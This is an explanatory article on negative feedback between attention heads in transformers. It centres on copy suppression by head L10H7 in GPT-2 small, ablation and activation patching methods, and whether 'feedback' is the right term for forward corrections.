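# Negative feedback between attention heads in transformers, and how to test for it causally

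## Attention heads, the residual stream and ablation

A transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT and most other text-generating systems, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Negative feedback occurs in some transformer language models when one head writes a strong signal in favour of some next word and a later head reads that signal and writes against it. Removing the first head also removes part of this opposition, so the model's output changes less than the size of the lost signal would suggest. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, because researchers routinely judge a component's importance by removing it.

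The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word of this prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the three heads that do most to write the right name into the output. When they removed all three at once, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. Two other heads, which lower the right name's score in the intact model, explain part of this compensation. After the removal, both lowered the score less, and one of them, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), even began to raise it slightly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later attributed 39% of the total compensation on this task to these two heads.

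*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the clearest figures for the interaction, measured as changes in the margin, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Removing the three heads that write the right name lowers the margin by about 0.304, and removing the two opposing heads raises it by 2.270. If the two groups acted independently, removing all five heads would raise the margin by 1.966, but the measured rise is 0.136. Without the first three heads, the opposing heads have no strong signal for the right name to oppose, so removing them raises the margin much less.

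### Logits and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Studies of a task with one right and one tempting wrong answer therefore usually report the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the tempting wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on prompts like the one above. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

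Between input and logits, the model keeps one vector per token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the sequence of these vectors the *residual stream*. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every attention head reads from it and adds a vector to it, and so does every MLP (multilayer perceptron), the other kind of component, which works on each position separately. At the end of the last layer the stream at a given position is simply a sum:

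$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} o_m$$

Here $x_0$ is the initial encoding and each $o$ is the vector one component added. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there for all later layers. A later component can erase an earlier contribution only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. An experimenter can therefore look for suppression in the vectors that heads write.

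### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's computation splits into two parts with separate weights. The query-key part sets the attention pattern, the weights with which the head draws on each earlier position. Leaving out a scaling constant and the normalisation at the layer's entrance, the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

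The matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the stream at each available position into a key. A position whose key matches the query gets a large share of the attention. The shares add up to one, so more attention to one position means less to the others.

The output-value part fixes what the head adds to the stream once the pattern is set:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

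The product $W_O W_V$ is a fixed matrix that maps the content of a source position to the vector the head writes. When a head attends to "Mary", this vector raises the logit of "Mary" in some heads and lowers it in others.

An earlier head can influence a later one by changing where it attends or what information it moves. If the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, the later head will attend to different words even though its weights haven't changed. When the attention pattern is held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. But the softmax makes the pattern depend non-linearly on the stream, which is one reason the combined effect of two heads may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

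### Direct effect and the final normalisation

The last step of the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_t$ for every token $t$. Since the stream is a sum, each component's share of a logit difference can be computed on its own. This share is the component's *direct effect*, what its output adds to the logits without passing through later components:

$$\text{direct effect of } c = \frac{o_c \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{s}$$

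The difficulty comes from the denominator $s$. Just before the unembedding, GPT-2 small normalises the stream by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by $s$, a measure of their spread. The subtraction causes no trouble, but $s$ depends on all components together, so removing one changes the scale for the rest. In an invented example, the outputs of all components sum to 20 along the direction that separates the two names, one head supplies 8 of the 20, and $s$ is 10. The logit difference is 2.0 and the head's direct effect is 0.8. Without the head the sum is 12. If $s$ also falls to 8, the new logit difference is 1.5, a drop of 0.5 instead of 0.8, even though the outputs of the other components are unchanged.

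Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, a small model, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed a head in the last attention layer. Because the attention heads and the MLP of each layer run in parallel in this model, no later component could respond to the removal, but the normalisation still offset part of the damage.

Researchers handle the problem in different ways. Wang and colleagues used unscaled products in part of their analysis, after finding that more careful treatments were complicated and gave similar results. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines the direct effect before the final normalisation. The software framework *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) freezes the scale and reports the remaining error. On a single prompt all components share $s$, so their ranking by direct effect is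 the same under each of these choices. A forecast of how much the logit difference will fall after a component is removed is less reliable than this ranking.

### The indirect object task

The prompt about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification. The first clause introduces two names, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the correct next token is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour back from the logits to 26 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

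| Role | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to the correct name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to the correct name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little in the intact model; support the correct name once the name movers are gone |
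| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Give the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy "John" onto the word that follows it, for the induction heads to find |

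The name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. To test what these heads write, the researchers took the stream at the position of a name, passed it through a head's output-value matrix and on to the logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output-value matrix and found the name among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, against 12% for an average head. Within this task, the negative name movers therefore seem to work against the right answer. McDougall and colleagues showed that, across ordinary text, L10H7 lowers the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat, a more general behavior they called copy suppression.

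The backup name movers are a loosely defined class. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the removal, and they called the choice arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model.

The circuit is also incomplete. Run alone, it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

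The 2022 circuit is dated as an account of how language models work, and GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current systems. Researchers still use both to test methods because few other models have heads with such well-documented roles. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses the name mover, backup and negative groups to test whether estimates of an intervention's effect help in choosing one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses the published heads in its search for small sets that suffice for the task, and also studies five GPT-2-small models that differ in random seed.

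Later evidence largely supports the central roles. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output, one at a time, with its output on a corrupted prompt, the three name movers produced the largest drops in the logit difference and the two negative name movers the largest rises. They found weaker support for the claim about the S-inhibition heads. Changing these heads' contribution to the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference through L9H9 and L10H0, as expected, but raised it slightly through L9H6.

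### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output so that it no longer carries its usual information. A *clean run* is a forward pass without ablation. Three kinds of replacement are common, and they differ in how much of the original output they preserve.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Mean ablation keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the head is writing some name, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. Wang and colleagues used reference sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary task prompts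 would have preserved information that helps to solve the task. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another example. The replacement is realistic in size and form, but it carries the other example's content.

*Activation patching* is the same operation with a chosen source. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) describes it as running the model on one prompt, replacing one component's output with its output on a second prompt, and recording how a readout such as the logit difference changes. Everything upstream of the patched component keeps its value from the first prompt, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the two prompts differ only in the names, the patch changes the information about names and preserves the shared grammar.

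Removing the name movers has a small effect in several setups, but its size varies and even its sign is uncertain. The original study found a 5% fall in the logit difference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a fall of about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a slight rise under mean ablation, from 3.484 to 3.520, and the figures in *Mechanistic Tomography* imply a rise of about 0.1 under zero ablation. The dependence between the name movers and the negative name movers is more consistent. With zero ablation, removing the negative name movers raises the margin by 2.335 if the name movers are present, but by only roughly 0.65 if they are already gone.

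The later heads could still change in all of these experiments, so the measured change combines the loss of the name movers' direct effect with every downstream change it caused. Wang and colleagues isolated the direct effect with a variant called path patching. They changed one head's output, held all other heads at their clean values and let only the MLPs recompute on the way to the logits. Neither procedure alone shows whether a later head's contribution depends on an earlier one. Kadu and colleagues point out that patching the earlier head lets the later one change too, while patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its clean value. An experimenter has to intervene on both to find out whether L10H7 would still lower the logit of "Mary" by the same amount without the name movers.

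## What negative feedback means in a network that runs forward

Feedback usually means that a signal returns to its source. A thermostat switches a heater on or off based on the room's temperature, and the heater changes the next temperature the thermostat measures. Two attention heads cannot form such a loop within one forward pass. L9H9 writes its vector to the residual stream in layer 9, before L10H7 runs. L10H7 can add a vector that cancels part of L9H9's, but it cannot make L9H9 write less.

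*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a transformer to a straight-line program, one without loops, in which each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes computation as running one way through depth, with no route back to the earlier stream. The restriction also holds across word positions. A head in layer 9 can read from any earlier word, but only what layers 0 to 8 have written there, so layer 10's output at one word doesn't reach layer 9 at the next.

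"Negative feedback" has a narrower meaning between attention heads. A later head reads the residual stream, which includes the earlier head's output, and adds a correction that opposes that output.

### A loop and a forward correction

The difference affects the arithmetic. Let $x$ be the signal before any opposition and $g$ the gain, the strength of the opposition per unit of signal. In a true loop, the opposition is proportional to the output $y$ that remains after correction:

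$$y = x - g\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \frac{x}{1+g}$$

A forward correction is proportional to the signal as it stood before the correction:

$$y = x - g\,x = (1-g)\,x$$

With $g = 0.4$, the loop leaves 0.71 of the signal and the forward correction leaves 0.60. The loop leaves more because its opposition weakens as the output shrinks, whereas the forward correction acts once, at full strength.

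| Gain $g$ | Left by a loop | Left by a forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

For small gains the formulas nearly agree. Above a gain of 1, the forward correction overshoots and flips the sign of the signal, while the balance point of a loop keeps its sign at any positive gain. A loop's output is also less sensitive to errors in the gain. If $g$ drifts from 0.4 to 0.5, the loop's output falls by about 7% and the forward correction's by about 17%. The choice of formula also affects the gain that researchers infer from data. If 60% of a signal survives, the forward formula gives a gain of 0.4, but the loop formula would give 0.67 and overstate the suppressor's strength.

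Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the forward form to whole layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They computed how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input, and looked for directions in which the response is a multiple $\lambda$ of the change. A change $\Delta$ then contributes $\Delta + \lambda\Delta$ in total, which is the forward formula with $g = -\lambda$. In Llama 3.1 8B, they examined cases where a layer opposes the one before it and took the fifty directions along which the earlier layer's output is strongest. These account for only a little over 15% of that output's variance. The values of $\lambda$ clustered around −1, where the later layer cancels the signal, and around 0.5, where it amplifies the signal by half. A later component can therefore have different gains in different directions. The result supports the formula but does not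 show that one head opposes another, because it concerns entire layers and the MLPs seem to carry out most of the correction.

Two suppressors in series multiply. The later one reads what the earlier one has left:

$$y = (1-g_1)(1-g_2)\,x$$

With both gains at 0.4, a signal of 1 is reduced to 0.36. Removing the earlier suppressor raises the result to 0.60, an increase of only 0.24 even though that suppressor had written −0.40, because the later suppressor now receives a larger signal and subtracts 0.40 instead of 0.24. If the earlier suppressor still affects the output but its effect is removed from the later one's input, each subtracts 0.40 and only 0.20 remains.

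GPT-2 small has such a pair in L10H7 and L11H10. McDougall and colleagues cut the paths from L10H7 to later components while leaving its direct effect on the logits in place. The model's prediction error rose, as expected if L11H10 now suppressed words that L10H7 had already suppressed. When they also left the path into L11H10 intact, the error rose only about half as much. The evidence is mixed because keeping that path made little difference to how far the model's overall predictions moved from those of the clean run.

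Both formulas approximate the behavior of real heads. Attention shares cannot exceed one, so a head's opposition is limited, and the gain is best read as a slope near the clean value.

### Four conditions

Let $w$ be the strength of the writer's signal, measured by its effect on the logit difference, and $s$ the later head's contribution to the same logit difference. Near the clean value, a simple description is

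$$s(w) = b - g\,w$$

where $b$ is a constant part that does not depend on the writer. A head is a genuine case of negative feedback if it meets four conditions:

1. Opposition: its contribution to the output has the opposite sign to the writer's effect.
2. Dependence: changing the writer's output, with everything else upstream left alone, changes that contribution.
3. Content: the opposition grows and shrinks with the signal that the writer carries. A disturbance of equal size that leaves the signal intact does not have the same effect.
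4. Presence in the clean run: the opposition exists before any intervention, and small changes around the writer's clean value are enough to reveal the dependence.

In an invented example, the writer contributes 1.0 and the suppressor −0.5, so the total is 0.5. Without the writer, the suppressor contributes −0.1, which is then the whole total. Removing the writer therefore lowers the total by 0.6 instead of 1.0, so the gain is 0.4, and the −0.1 that remains is the constant part. Dividing the size of the suppressor's clean output by the writer's would give 0.5, because that ratio includes the constant part as well as the response to the writer.

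The dependence may run through intermediate components, and it may act through the suppressor's attention or through the information the suppressor moves. Open-loop and closed-loop ablation test for this dependence, and graded interventions test the content condition.

"Content" here means whatever in the writer's output leads the suppressor to the predicted name. Researchers don't yet have a full description of it, but it includes more than the part of the output that points along the name's unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the stream from which the negative name movers form their queries. The larger the copy, the more these heads attended to the correct name, and this held when the researchers added only the part along the unembedding vector. But when they broke down L10H7's preference for the correct name over the other one, the part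 of the name movers' output at right angles to that vector mattered slightly more than the part along it.

### Hard cases

Some heads might lower a name's logit by the same amount regardless of the writer's output. Such a head opposes the writer in the clean run, and a ranking by direct effect would place it beside L10H7. It fails the dependence condition, since its gain is zero and its whole output is the constant part. Ahmad and colleagues fit a line to a component's contribution at several strengths of the writer's signal, so that the intercept gives the constant part and the slope gives the dependence. Of 81 downstream components they tested in four larger models, seven had slopes near zero.

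A common cause is harder to exclude. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers towards the correct name. If they steered L10H7 in the same way, L9H9 and L10H7 would both attend to "Mary" and write in opposite directions on prompt after prompt, even if neither influenced the other. The negative name movers' behaviour in the clean run is consistent with this explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that these heads share the name movers' properties except for the sign of what they write.

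McDougall and colleagues tested whether the negative name movers respond to the name movers' output or whether both respond to a common cause. They replaced only the input that the negative name movers receive from the name movers, using activations from prompts with unrelated names. The gap between the negative name movers' attention to the correct name and their attention to the other name fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, whereas it would have remained if a common cause explained it.

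One pair of heads in the same circuit, L10H0 and L10H7, does not meet the definition. L10H0 is a name mover, but heads within a layer of GPT-2 small run in parallel, so L10H7 cannot read what L10H0 writes. The two oppose each other in the output, and the opposition must come from inputs they share. L10H7 therefore provides negative feedback on L9H6 and L9H9 but not on L10H0, while L11H10, a layer later, can respond to all three. Because the definition applies to pairs of components, calling L10H7 a feedback head is incomplete without naming the component whose output it responds to.

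Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring layers' outputs oppose each other directly or because of a shared confounder. They varied how much of the earlier layer's output the next layer received, from none to double the normal amount. The opposition grew almost linearly with that amount, which points to direct dependence. When the output was removed entirely, some layers wrote in the direction of the missing signal. The researchers caution that such extreme settings put the model in states that do not occur in ordinary use.

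A prompt can also instruct the model to suppress a word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the answer word. When the word's probability without the instruction was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered it by 0.90 when the model complied and by 0.19 when it failed. Late attention layers pushed against the forbidden word. When the model had complied, replacing the late-layer residual stream with its values from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, which shows that the instruction is a cause of the suppression.

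To tell whether the suppression is feedback, an experimenter would still have to keep the instruction fixed and vary the signal for "Paris". If the late heads suppress "Paris" just as strongly when no earlier component promotes it, they are responding only to the instruction and fail the dependence condition. If the instruction sets the gain and the strength of the promoted answer determines the amount of suppression, the heads meet the condition.

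Rana's comparison of successes and failures gives little support to a fixed gain. In failures, the last layer's MLP raised the word's logit more than in successes (12.4 against 9.7), while attention lowered it less (0.8 against 1.2). But the successes and failures came from different prompts, and attention runs before the MLP within a layer, so it could not have responded to that MLP's output.

Backup heads are the hardest case for the definition. When the name movers write a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, whereas backup heads, which would otherwise raise its logit, attend to it less. In both kinds of head, the contribution falls as the writer's signal rises. If an ablation moves a suppressor's contribution from −0.5 to −0.1 and a backup head's from 0 to 0.4, the two heads offset the same amount of damage. Only the suppressor opposed the writer before the ablation,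 so the backup head fails the opposition condition.

This boundary separates heads with the same slope by their starting point, which could seem arbitrary. Ahmad and colleagues use slope alone and call any component with a negative slope a counterweight. Their grouping is useful for predicting what an ablation will do. The narrower definition is more useful for explaining the intact model, where a suppressor changes the answer and an idle backup head hardly does. The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different information. Strengthening the part of L9H9's output along the name's unembedding vector increased the negative heads' attention to the name but did not produce the expected fall in the backup heads' attention.

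L10H7 showed the reverse change of sign after the name movers were removed. This does not violate the opposition condition, which requires only that the head oppose the name movers in the clean run, as L10H7 did. In the linear description, the change means only that the head's constant part is slightly above zero.

### Where signals do return

Language models contain a literal loop when they generate text. The model produces a token, the software appends it to the prompt, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. L10H7 can then affect L9H9 one step later, but only by changing which token the model outputs. If L10H7 lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.9 to 0.6 and the model still outputs "Mary", L9H9 receives the same input as it would have without the suppression.

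Some recent designs widen this channel. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) combines the top-layer state at one position with the input at the next. To allow parallel training, it runs the whole stack over the text several times, and the hidden states stop changing after three passes. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds a second residual stream that carries information from token to token. Every attention layer and MLP reads from and writes to this stream, so training determines where the feedback starts and ends, and both end up mostly in the middle layers.

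Ye and colleagues added return paths to models without changing the weights. In Gemma3-4B, feeding a deep layer's full state back to an earlier layer cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.7 to 22.8. Feeding back only what the layers in between had added cut it to 21.9. These paths are literal feedback, but they need not be negative feedback, because the later results they add to earlier states don't have to oppose anything.

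Looped models go further and run the same layers repeatedly. In the standard version that *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) describes, the output of one pass becomes the input of the next. A suppressor in such a model can change what the writer reads on the following pass, and hence what the writer writes. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, analyse models of this type that also feed the original input $e$ into every pass. Without the non-linear terms, the update is

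$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e$$

In one dimension, with $A = -g$ and $B = 1$, this is the loop from the formula above, and its balance point is $e/(1+g)$. With $e = 1$ and $g = 0.4$, the values start at 1 and then go to 0.60, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.72, approaching 0.71. The forward correction is this loop stopped after one step. With $g = 1.5$, the values swing more widely at each step and never settle at the balance point of 0.40, so a loop that works in discrete steps settles only if the gain is below 1.

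In general, a loop settles when the spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured values of 0.45 to 0.52 in three trained models to which other researchers had added loops. In a wider comparison of four looped models, three settled quickly and one, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting. Settling does not prove that the feedback is negative, because the spectral radius does not depend on sign. For example, a one-dimensional loop with $A = 0.5$ has positive feedback and settles at twice its input.

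### The dispute over the word

Looped models have feedback in the full sense, so one can argue against using the word for ordinary transformers. Neuroscientists already distinguish the two arrangements. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the example of the retina, where horizontal cells send inhibition back to the photoreceptors. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) cites the fly's antennal lobe, where local neurons scale down odour signals on their way forward. L10H7's wiring resembles the fly's circuit, and "feedforward inhibition" would describe it without suggesting that the component writing the signal adjusts, that the signal settles, or that overshoot is impossible.

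If depth is treated as time, feedback does not require a path back to the component that wrote to the residual stream. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) presents the view that each layer's addition to the stream is one step in the movement of a dynamical system. *Mixture-of-Control* (2026) connects this view to control theory. It starts from a system under state feedback, in which the control signal is a gain multiplied by the current state, and divides time into steps. The resulting equation has the form of a forward pass, with the residual stream as the state. On this reading, a layer can provide feedback by responding to the current state and changing the next one, as a thermostat does with temperature.

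The analogy works best when many layers share the correction. A total gain of 0.4 leaves 0.60 of the signal if one component applies it, 0.64 if two apply half each, and 0.67 in the limit of very many small steps, which is the exponential decay of a continuous feedback system. A single head such as L10H7 is a poor match because it acts once, with weights that no other layer shares, and cannot correct its own error.

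"Feedforward inhibition" also has a drawback. In control engineering, a feedforward controller measures a disturbance before it reaches the output, while a feedback controller measures the output. L10H7 responds to the model's running prediction, an early version of the output, regardless of which earlier components produced it. The word "feedforward" doesn't capture this similarity to feedback control. The main studies use other terms, such as copy suppression, correction or counterweights. "Negative feedback" is a defensible name for what the suppressor responds to, provided that calculations for an ordinary transformer use $(1-g)x$ and not $x/(1+g)$.

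## How one head in GPT-2 small suppresses a copied word

GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "war". In a post about their 2023 work on copy suppression, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without head L10H7, the model predicts "love" instead. Components in earlier layers tend to repeat words from the text, most likely "love" in this case. L10H7 lowers the logit for "love" enough that "war" becomes the top prediction.

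The process takes place at the word "and", where the model has to predict the next token:

1. Components before layer 10 add vectors to the residual stream that point along the unembedding vector of "love".
2. L10H7 computes its query from this stream. The query matches the key at the earlier word "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's output-value part turns the content of that position into a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love". Adding this vector to the stream at "and" lowers the logit of "love".

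Researchers observe the first step with the *logit lens*, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. None of the steps depends on the proverb. Given "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier components favour a second "Adobe", and L10H7 suppresses it. Lowering the logit of "Adobe" is enough to make the correct word, "passwords", more likely, because the softmax redistributes the lost probability among all other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. In the task with Mary and John, however, the copied word is the right answer.

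McDougall and colleagues measured how common copy suppression is in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten strongest predictions at the head's input, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases. This figure covers only predictions where the head had the greatest effect, so its average behaviour may differ.

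Repeated sequences of random tokens provide another check, because they contain no grammar, names or facts. Induction heads continue such a sequence by copying the token that came next the first time. L10H7 lowers that token's logit more than any other head in GPT-2 small does, and it also ranked first for suppression in the name task. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses this result to study how models choose between a known fact and a conflicting statement in the prompt. Earlier work had concluded that certain heads suppress the false statement. If those heads behave like L10H7, they would also suppress the copying of a true statement.

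### The evidence in the weights

Tests on prompts cover only the words in those prompts, but we can use the head's weights to test all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary if we know what the head receives as input.

McDougall and colleagues represented the attended token by its *effective embedding*, the output of the first MLP when the model processes that token alone. The raw embedding seems to matter little after the first MLP. Subtracting it from the residual stream there slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

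Let $e_s$ be the effective embedding of token $s$ and $u_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$. The effect on the logit of $t$ when the head attends only to $s$ is then, apart from normalisation,

$$\mathrm{OV}_{t,s} = u_t^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, e_s$$

or, for all pairs of tokens at once, $W_U^{\top} W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. Each column of this matrix lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to one particular token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, which would happen by chance for about 0.02%. For 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%.

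The 84.70% is a share of the vocabulary, so it counts common and rare words equally. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the", "in" and "to", which make up much of ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave an earlier word more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, that word was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

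A second matrix describes where the head looks. It takes the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and the effective embedding of a word in the text as the key:

$$\mathrm{QK}_{t,s} = u_t^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, e_s$$

In matrix form this is $W_U^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. Each row gives the attention scores of all possible source tokens when the residual stream contains only a prediction of one token. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. For example, if the stream contained only a prediction of "love", the head would attend more to "love" than to any other token in the vocabulary.

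GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a simpler explanation is possible. The head might match similar vectors, and so attend to earlier copies of the current word, without responding to predictions. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using embeddings for both the query and the key. The typical rank of the matching word then dropped from first to between 64th and 79th. The pattern was reversed for L3H0, a duplicate token head, which does attend to earlier copies of the current word. Its matching word ranked second with an embedding as the query and around 1,900th with a prediction.

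Both matrices are based on much cleaner inputs than the head receives in practice. On predictions where L10H7 was most useful, the researchers kept only the part of its key input that lies along the word's effective embedding. Attention to the two most-attended words fell by a median of 0.09, a large drop compared with their average attention of 0.21. With a better approximation of the key, computed by running the model with almost no attention to other words, the median drop was 0.06. The weights show what the head tends to do, but the simplified inputs leave out a good part of what drives its attention on real text.

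### How much of the head's effect this explains

The figure of 76.9% comes from an ablation that removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. It restricts the head in two ways:

- **Where it reads from.** At each position, the ablation keeps only what the head moves from the 5% of source words that the logit lens shows as most strongly predicted there. It replaces the contributions from all other words with averages.
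- **What it writes.** For each source word, the ablation keeps only the part of the head's output along that word's own unembedding vector, and only if this part lowers the logit.

For "All's fair in love and", the head may still lower the logit of "love" because it attends to "love", but it can do almost nothing else.

The researchers then compared the model's predictions with and without the ablation. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share of the effect explained is

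$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is an average divergence from the clean run over OpenWebText.

| Restriction on the head | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only where it reads from | 95.2% |
| Only what it writes | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Restricting the sources removes less than 5 percentage points of the head's effect, compared with almost 19 for restricting the output. Most of the unexplained effect is therefore in what the head writes, at least by this measure. The ablation preserves 88.1% of the effect in the 1% of predictions where removing the head changes the output most.

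The result depends on the measure, as McDougall and colleagues found when they repeated the calculation with the change in the model's loss. The ablation preserved 82% of the average change, in which increases and decreases cancel, but only 45% of the average absolute change. One reason the measures differ is that the KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable. If L10H7 shifts the logit of an improbable token that turns out to be correct, the loss can change noticeably even though the divergence barely does. The ablation discards such shifts because it keeps only words that the model already predicts strongly.

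L10H7's score of 76.9% was the highest among the heads in layers 9 to 11, but many heads that do not specialise in suppression also scored above 50%. A score of 50% or 60% would therefore be weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression, and comparing L10H7's score with those of the other heads is more informative than comparing it with zero.

The ablation also keeps the head's actual attention weights and only selects among them. It therefore shows that the head reads mostly from words the model is predicting, but not that the predictions cause the attention. A stricter test recalculates the attention to each word using only the part of the residual stream along that word's unembedding vector. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect. The share rose to 61% after the researchers added the unembedding vectors of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the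 vocabulary. The fitted values make this version easier to pass than the first, though the researchers measured the result on text they had not used for fitting.

### The remaining quarter

Part of the gap comes from suppression of related words. In 42% of the cases from OpenWebText, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed tokens, but another token was suppressed more. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended word, such as a plural, another verb form, or the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. For example, attention to "prisons" suppresses "prison", and attention to "Wrap" suppresses "wrapping". The ablation removes much of this suppression because it keeps only the part of the output along the attended word's own vector.

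Similar words have similar unembedding vectors, so lowering one word's logit also lowers the other's to some extent. But the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, so McDougall and colleagues concluded that similarity doesn't explain the whole effect. They suggest that the head performs *semantic copy suppression*, suppressing a family of related tokens.

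The query is harder to explain. L10H7's attention also depends on the part of the residual stream at right angles to the predicted word's unembedding vector, and this part is still unexplained. It does not seem to serve a separate function, because on prompts where removing the part along the unembedding vector mattered more, removing the perpendicular part tended to matter more too. The cases where the stricter test failed badly are also evidence against a separate function. In 39 of 57 such cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test overlooks copy suppression of proper names.

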